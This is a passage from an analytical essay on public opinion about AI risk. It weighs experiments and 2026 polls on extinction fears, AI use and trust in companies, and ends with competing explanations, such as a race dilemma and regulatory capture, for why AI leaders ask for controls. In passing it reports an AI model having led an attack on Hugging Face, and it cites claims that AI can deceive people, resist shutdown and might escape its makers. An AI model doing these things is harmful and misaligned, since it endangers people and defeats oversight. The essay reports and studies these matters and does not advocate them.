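Because participants were assigned their headlines, differences between the groups are good evidence of what the headlines caused. But the ratings show only the immediate effect of one short reading session. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), an experiment on other messages about AI, has the same limitation. It calls for studies that follow people over time, since nobody knows which message has more influence when people repeatedly encounter contradictory ones. By early 2024, Hoes and Gilardi's participants had also lived through a year of extinction warnings, which some in the control group had presumably read, so the experiment's five headlines may have had less effect than the first few warnings people saw.

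Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read extinction news with a control group that read no news, but an editor usually chooses between an extinction story and some other story. If a newspaper runs five pieces on superintelligence instead of five on benefit fraud algorithms, its readers may care about the algorithms as much as before but never learn that one is cutting off their neighbours' payments. The group that read about immediate harms is a better comparison for measuring what those readers lose.

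Rating scales can also miss a trade-off, because participants can rate every risk highly, while legislators have limited time to spend on them. California's legislature spent months of 2024 on SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic AI risks, and nobody can observe what its members would otherwise have done with that time. At the 2023 Senate hearing where Altman proposed licensing, though, senators also pressed him on elections, jobs, copyright and liability.

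*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. It concludes that attention to immediate concerns has not fallen, and in some cases has grown, alongside discussion of extinction. This is good evidence against the claim that present harms have vanished from politics, but weaker evidence against the claim that they would otherwise have had more attention, just as growing opposition to data centres doesn't refute Lennard.

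A better test of the press would count stories on fraud, bias and surveillance in the weeks before and after Coxon's thread, and compare outlets that covered the thread heavily with outlets that barely mentioned it. Similar counts of hearings and bills could test the claim about legislators, though they would take years to collect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

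People who worry about extinction have sometimes read too much into the experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Hoes checked the claim that discussing long-term risks distracts from present ones "and the claim simply is not true". The paper's title encourages that reading. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

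### Attention without action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

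The test makes people choose, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not, but it asks them to guess what would move them. It also used only three messages per theme, so a single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score for extinction to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of relevant personal experience. These explanations are plausible, but the ranking doesn't test them.

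A randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026 found much the same thing, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another LessWrong post. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had participants read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of any harm. On the Manifund funding page *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group acknowledged that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise anyone outside it.

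Trippenbach and colleagues also tracked online searches over a much longer period than any survey experiment covers. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Until then, extinction warnings had apparently not held the public's attention long enough to displace much else. That may have changed with Coxon's thread in September 2026.

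### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk, which gave them a much fuller argument than a headline can. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and put counterarguments to him, before the audience asked its own questions. The audience took the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

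About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Only 35 people changed their answer, and 29 of those raised it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
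|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing before. The pattern suggests that newcomers are easiest to persuade, which makes sense because people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down, too few to support a conclusion.

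Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who learned a lot that evening might well have decided, looking back, that they had known only a little beforehand. That could produce some of the pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

The audience was also unusual. People who go to a talk with that title are already interested, and this group's average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The wording about unimpeded companies probably raised their answers too. People who left before the second survey may have been less impressed than those who stayed. Some may have felt obliged to report more concern after listening to Soares, who was also one of the researchers.

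Without a control group, nobody can separate these influences from the effect of the argument. Kestin and Soares could have given the same two surveys to people at a different book talk, or given half the audience the talk a week later. A follow-up survey some months later would have shown whether the change lasted. They asked nothing about present harms, so the surveys can't show whether people who became more worried about extinction became less worried about those harms.

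### Who gives the warning

Readers may respond differently to the same extinction warning when it comes from a chief executive, a professor or a government official. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this by giving randomly chosen groups an identical text and changing only the speaker's name and job. Researchers who tested messages about AI's effect on the environment found that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them, but unlike AI company leaders, neither has an AI product to sell.

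The nearest evidence comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of sessions, in July and August, with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

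For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no scores or number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the improvement can't be attributed to the hack alone.

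Conservatives may have distrusted the executives. In a June 2026 Verasight poll (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026), 43% of American adults thought AI companies proposed rules mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. Or the participants may have found an event more convincing than a prediction, whoever made the prediction. Engagious could have distinguished between the two explanations by having Amodei describe the hack to one group and an unnamed narrator describe it to another.

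Engagious had expected that it would have to start with people's present concerns, so both scripts covered jobs, data centres and children before catastrophe. Campaigners were therefore using harms that Ball and Lennard care about to get people to listen to the warnings of catastrophe that both distrust. In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script, including federal testing and a way to shut a model down, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe.

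## What the public thinks of everyday AI tools and of frontier risk

Opinion polls reach people who have heard warnings about AI for years and, in most cases, have used it themselves. Polls can't isolate what changed anyone's mind the way an experiment can when it measures how five headlines change a reader's answers in one sitting.

People know about everyday AI tools and frontier risk in different ways, and they judge the tools largely from use. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise her insurance policy can check the summary against the policy for mistakes, then decide whether to ask again. Many Americans have had this kind of experience. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, reports that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information, and that 38% of employed adults use them for work.

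Almost nobody outside a few companies can judge frontier risk firsthand. Even METR's investigators could not query the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. People who wonder whether such a system could escape its makers have to rely on what Coxon, Amodei or a journalist says, so their opinion of frontier risk depends on whom they believe.

Everyday tools also have effects that users can't see, so the difference is one of degree. A chatbot user doesn't know what the company does with her data or how many employers have stopped hiring because of AI. Balara (2026) reported in April on a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps. The figures were 56% and 21% for job creation, and 30% and 26% for voters' own lives. People judged AI much more harshly on matters they mostly hear about than on their own lives. But people often think the country is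 doing worse than they are themselves, so this gap may not be specific to AI.

### How many people fear extinction

Pollsters have reported very different levels of fear, depending on what they asked. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, from 29 May to 3 June. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, taken in September after Coxon's resignation. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national poll of adults, came out on 30 September.

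| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, September | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate", including 17% who were "almost certain"; 22% said very small or none |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

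Quinnipiac's wording makes it easy to express concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. Politico's "moderate" may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. The Argument's question comes closest to asking what people expect, and it produced by far the lowest figure. A real increase in fear between June and September may also explain some of the difference, but three polls that asked different questions can't establish that.

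Landymore's headline overstated the poll's findings. Politico asked about the probability of disaster, and a person who sees a moderate chance of it is not necessarily terrified. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published two days earlier, had a more accurate headline.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same three years of warnings and better chatbots, so these alone can't explain the difference. Liberals may have become more suspicious of technology companies as the companies' leaders grew closer to President Trump, though these figures don't test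 that explanation.

People are more afraid of humans misusing AI than of AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026).

### How fast AI should develop

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow".

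Amodei called for a slowdown 12 days before the poll began, but most Americans already favoured one. YouGov (2026) had found a similar majority in a poll with The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, when 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. A year before that, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

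Democrats and Republicans may have moved in opposite directions even though the total held steady. In the YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said so. Trump had attacked the idea of pacing ten days before the AP-NORC interviews began, and some Republicans may have followed him. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the polls differ in other ways. About 12% of YouGov's respondents gave no opinion on the speed of AI, compared with almost none of AP-NORC's.

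About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Both goals are easy to agree with. Quinnipiac asked a harder question, whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. That question did not mention Trump's objection about China, however. Slightly fewer than half of the AP-NORC respondents thought it highly important for the government to compete with China.

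Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on whether people can choose to slow it instead. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Campaigners for either a pause or a slowdown could therefore cite September polls in their favour.

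### People who use AI and people who don't

The most detailed American evidence on whether people who use AI heavily see it differently from people who don't comes from the University of Pennsylvania. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers of 1,320 adults to a survey that ran from 16 June to 19 July and ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Annenberg sorted people into 253 non-users, 583 light users and 483 heavy users, based on how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it once or twice or a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day.

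Respondents said what impact they thought AI would have over the next ten years, first on the United States and then on particular areas. The table shows how many expected a somewhat or very negative impact.

| Impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
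| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic than non-users about AI's impact on the country. The 25-point gap between the two groups is very unlikely to be chance, since the margin of error is roughly 8 points for non-users and 6 for heavy users. Still, as many heavy users expected a positive impact as a negative one.

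The three groups gave nearly identical answers on jobs and privacy. The gap on education is large, perhaps because users can judge for themselves whether a chatbot explains algebra well. They can't learn from a chatbot whether other employers will cut staff or what happens to their data, so they depend on the news for that, as non-users do.

About as many heavy users as non-users worry about AI's impact on jobs and privacy, but heavy users' worry seems milder. Among non-users, 41% expected a "very negative" impact on jobs, compared with 26% of heavy users. On privacy, the figures were 51% and 39%.

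Another survey seems to contradict Annenberg's. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. The questions may explain the difference, since Anthropic asked people whether they were personally worried, whereas Annenberg asked what they expected to happen. A programmer who uses AI all day may expect many people to lose their jobs to it but think he will keep his.

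### Why the comparison does not prove that use changes minds

Another possible explanation is that people who dislike AI avoid it. Annenberg's earlier survey, of 1,330 adults in February and March, offers weak evidence for this. In it, 72% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, compared with 52% of light users and 31% of non-users. The gap between heavy users and non-users was even wider than their gap on AI's impact on the country as a whole, although using a chatbot shows hardly anyone how AI is used in medical research. General optimism about AI could explain both the heavy use and the high expectations for medical research.

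The same survey gives another reason for caution. In the spring, 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. By the summer, the gap had grown from 12 to 25 points, although overall opinion had barely changed. Meanwhile, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. If some people who disliked AI stopped using it and joined the non-users, the gap would have grown without anyone changing their mind. The groups are also small enough that chance could explain much of the growth.

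Age doesn't explain the gap between non-users and heavy users. Older people were more likely to be non-users, but they were also less negative about AI. 30% of people aged 65 and over expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 47% of those under 30. The gap is therefore probably even larger among people of the same age.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, so researchers could check whether those who started using AI between spring and summer became more hopeful. The published tables don't include that comparison. An even better test would be to give a random half of a group of non-users a chatbot subscription and some help getting started, then ask both halves the same questions six months later.

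Opposition to data centres is a useful contrast because people can see the buildings without using AI. Annenberg found that the share of people who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, with increases of 11 or 12 points among non-users, light users and heavy users.

Annenberg's two surveys covered 13 areas of life, from utility bills to competition with China, but not loss of control, so they don't show whether heavy users take Coxon's warnings less seriously. Anthropic's survey comes closer, because its list of 20 possible harms included AI "going rogue". The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters, who tend to be young, male and well educated. Even so, 74% of them thought the government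 should be involved in AI, compared with 71% of everybody. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 71% of non-users.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users in an August survey were worried about AI.

People also seem to judge unfamiliar uses of AI much as they judge familiar ones. In a survey of 2,500 adults in March, CBS News (2026) found that people who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using it for analysis. Presumably few of them have seen military AI, so a general attitude to the technology probably influenced both answers.

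### Familiarity and knowledge

Comparisons over time show the opposite pattern from Annenberg's comparison between groups. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its annual survey with Bentley University, 70% of Americans now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, nearly back to its 2023 level of 40%. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47%. Of all adults, 9% thought AI does more good than harm, and 52% thought it does both equally.

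People who use AI more do not always approve of it more. In Annenberg's summer survey, 37% of people under 30 were heavy users, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over, yet the younger group was more pessimistic about AI. They may be worried about the job market they have only just entered. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year.

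People can also use AI without knowing what it can do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which published it, campaigns for limits on advanced AI and so had an interest in the results. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved it safe. Before answering questions about "Superhuman AI", respondents read a description that mentioned "enormous benefits", "extreme risks" and the possibility that such systems would follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. Few people can have had a settled opinion on that beforehand, so the description probably influenced their answers.

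Bryson Gillette, a public relations firm, also asked people 16 questions about what AI can already do and grouped them by how many they got right. Those who got more right were much more likely to consider human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

| Correct answers | Share of respondents | Called extinction a good reason not to develop it | Called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI |
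|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 | 24% | 79% | 91% |
| 8 to 11 | 61% | 65% | 83% |
| 0 to 7 | 15% | 48% | 68% |

This is weaker evidence than it seems that informed people fear AI more. The test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who believes those things is bound to find the risks more convincing, so the score partly measures the fear it is supposed to explain. Low scorers were also less likely to accept the benefits, which suggests they were less sure about AI altogether.

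The survey suggests that everyday use of AI teaches people little about what the newest models can do. The three groups used AI about as often as adults in general, though the low scorers were more likely never to have tried it. Among daily users, 39% favoured unrestricted development, the same share as among the people who scored lowest on the test.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts for *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). Each participant rated how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable they found 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71 that ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

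So the German experts resemble Annenberg's heavy users more than Bryson Gillette's high scorers. They had chosen to work on AI, which raises the same question of cause and effect. The earlier studies that Brauner and colleagues review also disagree. One found that people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier, while another found that technical competence and familiarity with AI were associated with greater trust.

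Brauner and colleagues also describe a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, published in 2021. People in richer countries mostly expressed worry, while those in developing countries were more enthusiastic. The survey predates ChatGPT, but it is a reason not to assume that people elsewhere share Americans' views of AI.

### Trust in AI companies

Most people learn about frontier risk from others, so it matters whether they trust the companies that know most about it. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list.

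| Institution | Share who trust it to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic sells AI and uses the survey to support its own policy proposals. But the 15% figure is unflattering to its own industry, and other pollsters have found similar distrust, so Anthropic's interest is not a reason to doubt it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. Bryson Gillette's respondents ranked the companies fourth among the bodies that should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, behind scientific organisations and government regulators. Only the respondents who knew least about AI put the companies first.

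People can believe AI leaders' warnings and still suspect that the rules they propose would favor their own companies. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. In the earlier Verasight poll, in June, 43% said that AI companies propose rules mainly to benefit themselves.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports how people responded to a warning from Elon Musk. The polling firm asked 1,087 adults open questions between 23 March and 3 April and recorded their spoken answers. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to do so. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the technology he warned about. A significant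 minority thought his intelligence and record made him a better choice than most.

Most of Slingshot's respondents had little to say about particular AI companies because they couldn't tell them apart. A company with a better safety record than its rivals may therefore get little credit for it. Anthropic did get credit, across party lines, for refusing to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government had blacklisted the company after the refusal, and some respondents took that as proof that Anthropic was right. The refusal was much easier to understand than a safety policy, and it had obviously hurt the company.

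Party politics also affects trust. In the Rutgers survey, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence remained at 46%. In between, a Republican had replaced a Democrat in the White House, and AI tools had presumably improved equally for both parties. But 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

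### Concern when asked and concern volunteered

People may never have thought about whether AI might end humanity until a pollster asks them. Many say yes, but that answer is weak evidence of how much the subject matters to them. The Argument's survey also asked voters for the two issues they cared about most, and only 6% named AI. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues.

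These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought it likely. Most of the 6% who put AI at the top therefore did not expect extinction, and were presumably thinking about jobs, children or data centres.

Anthropic's survey found a similar ranking even though it showed people a list of harms. Job loss worried 64% of respondents, dependence on AI for thinking 56% and misinformation 52%. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism also ranked above AI "going rogue". A list reminds people of harms they wouldn't have mentioned themselves, so concern about rogue AI would probably have ranked no higher if Anthropic had asked an open question.

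Slingshot's open-ended first question asked people how they felt about artificial intelligence. The largest group, a third of them, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people raised frontier risk, remarking that even the builders of AI didn't seem to feel in control of it. Separately, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,100 adults what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Many found AI useful and exciting but wanted it safe, transparent and firmly under human control. However, these people had chosen to talk to an AI interviewer, and a question about company leaders encourages people to think about control.

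Slingshot's and The Argument's surveys both took place months before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's thread, so more people may now raise the subject themselves. The interviews that Ortutay and Sanders added to the AP-NORC results suggest how it might come up. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film Terminator, which he said people relate to, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Some of the voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher may feel the same, since people have little reason to prioritize something they think they can't affect.

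## Why company leaders ask for controls: five explanations compared

In their Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had pleaded on the same day for strict limits. They read this as an admission that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column and added that perhaps the companies just wanted regulation to cement their market position and block new competitors.

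Commentators have offered five main explanations for why company leaders ask for controls. The same request can fit several motives, but different motives should lead to different conduct. The record since 2023 is long enough to test the explanations against what companies gave up before any law required it, how they treated actual bills, and what they lobbied for in private.

### Sincere concern

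In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes the fullest case that the leaders mean what they say. He begins with people who have no company to promote. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, though it could have cost him $2 million in equity. Nor does a financial stake in AI determine who is afraid of it, since Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

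Alexander's second argument is that Amodei can't have invented his fears about AI to help Anthropic sell shares, because he expressed them before the company existed. In October 2013, before OpenAI existed either, he took part in a debate about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and the transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. The plan Amodei published in September 2026 closely resembles that proposal.

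We would expect a leader who is sincerely afraid to keep asking for controls when the politics turn hostile, make some sacrifices early, and support bills that bind his own company. Amodei kept asking when he published his November principles after Trump had called pacing a "sick conspiracy". Anthropic has also made some sacrifices, but its record on bills is mixed because it gave SB 1047 only lukewarm approval.

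Altman remarked on the threat from superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, so he passes Alexander's test of dates as well as Amodei does. Yet in 2025 he called prior government approval "disastrous". So a person's early fear of AI is a poor guide to which rules he will support once he runs a company.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, accept that the founders of both companies feared unrestrained corporate AI. They argue that market incentives then co-opted the companies. If so, Alexander is right about 2013, but that tells us less about 2026 than he thinks.

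Employees have defended their own motives too. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, wrote that everyone he knew who had signed the July letter was sincere. He suspected that people look for ulterior motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories really believed the danger was so serious, which may be true of some critics. Most signatories don't decide what their companies lobby for, though, so their sincerity is only indirect evidence about their leaders' motives.

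### A race that no company can leave alone

Amodei's own explanation is that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. In September he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026), by a supporter of the July letter, similarly blames market competition and the need to justify high valuations.

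In a simple version of this prisoner's dilemma, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. Each outcome gives a company points, which stand for everything it cares about, including profit and avoiding a disaster. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
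| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and 0 points by slowing. A is better off racing in both cases. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down.

Now suppose a law takes two points from any company that races. If its rival slows down, A gets 2 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, A loses 1 point by racing and gets 0 by slowing down. Slowing down is the better choice in both cases, so both companies have a selfish reason to ask for a law that fines them.

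If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to take the easy steps alone and ask the government to impose the burdensome ones on everybody. That matches what they did. Altman quickly copied Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, who take no time away from research, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to slow down. The waiting period that Anthropic later adopted is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

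But the game's payoffs are the same for a safety pact and a cartel, so they don't explain why both companies prefer slowing together. The companies might value safety, or they might save money by training fewer models while charging the same for subscriptions, which is roughly what the subscribers suing them suspect.

Spending helps to tell the explanations apart, because a cartel would cut it. The economist Tyler Cowen calls investment in computing power "the real variable to watch", and observed in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026) that it was intensifying despite talk of a pause. This counts against a cartel that is already working. The game also predicts rising investment while no law exists, but leaders who don't mean what they say would spend in the same way.

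Cowen's own theory is that the leaders sincerely worry about safety but worry even more that a rival will win. He draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, *The AGI Chronicles*, in which Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI.

This makes the game harder to solve. Suppose A thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, so it loses 10 points, rather than getting 0, if it slows down while B races. The two-point fine still works if A expects B to obey the law. If A expects B to cheat, it loses 1 point by racing and 10 by slowing, so it races and pays the fine. Distrustful rivals therefore need a way to check on each other as well as a penalty, which is a good reason for Amodei to have put evaluators first.

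### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form. Bruce Yandle, also an economist, later added the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers liked it because it shut their legal competitors. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, explains that such an alliance need not be cynical, because people in an industry can share the campaigners' concerns. The rules still tend to burden small firms and newcomers most.

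Alexander's evidence of sincerity doesn't touch this version of the theory, because nobody in it has to be lying.

Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, offers the airlines as a precedent. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), he writes that the airlines took control of their regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 40 years, the board never approved a new trunk carrier, or major national airline. The example also helps correct VandeHei and Allen, who found it remarkable that businesses would ask for limits on competition.

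Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big business doesn't need to capture the rules because it has "custody, as the father of the regulations". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute similarly argues that legislators who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate. The institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* develops this point.

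A company that wanted to keep rivals out should favour rules that are expensive to comply with, resist exemptions for small firms, and welcome a specialised regulator that it could influence. The licensing agency Altman proposed would have suited such a company best, although he asked for lighter rules for start-ups. Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation less well, because it asked California to drop the planned Frontier Model Division and endorsed SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues.

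Anthropic's October draft supports Carney on authorship, since a company wrote a bill to regulate its own industry, but its contents do not. Evaluators could certify themselves and no agency could set safety standards, so the draft would have protected companies more from regulators than from new competitors, who would have found the rules fairly cheap to meet.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, argued in September that regulatory capture does not explain calls for a pause, and Cowen agrees. In the airlines case, the board kept newcomers out while the established airlines went on flying and charging high fares. A pause, by contrast, stops the established companies from doing what they do best, while a smaller rival can keep working until it catches up.

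Pacing has a similar effect, at least in the form Amodei prefers. A company would have to wait each time it made a much stronger model, so the leading company would wait most often and its rivals would have time to catch up.

The best reply to Tabarrok's argument is that if every company had to improve at the same capped rate, whoever was ahead when the law passed would stay ahead. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning and has boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion. Tabarrok's argument is therefore strong against a pause and fairly strong against the waiting period, but it doesn't help with a uniform cap. It also doesn't apply to licensing, which lets licence holders carry on while newcomers wait for approval.

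### Warnings as advertising

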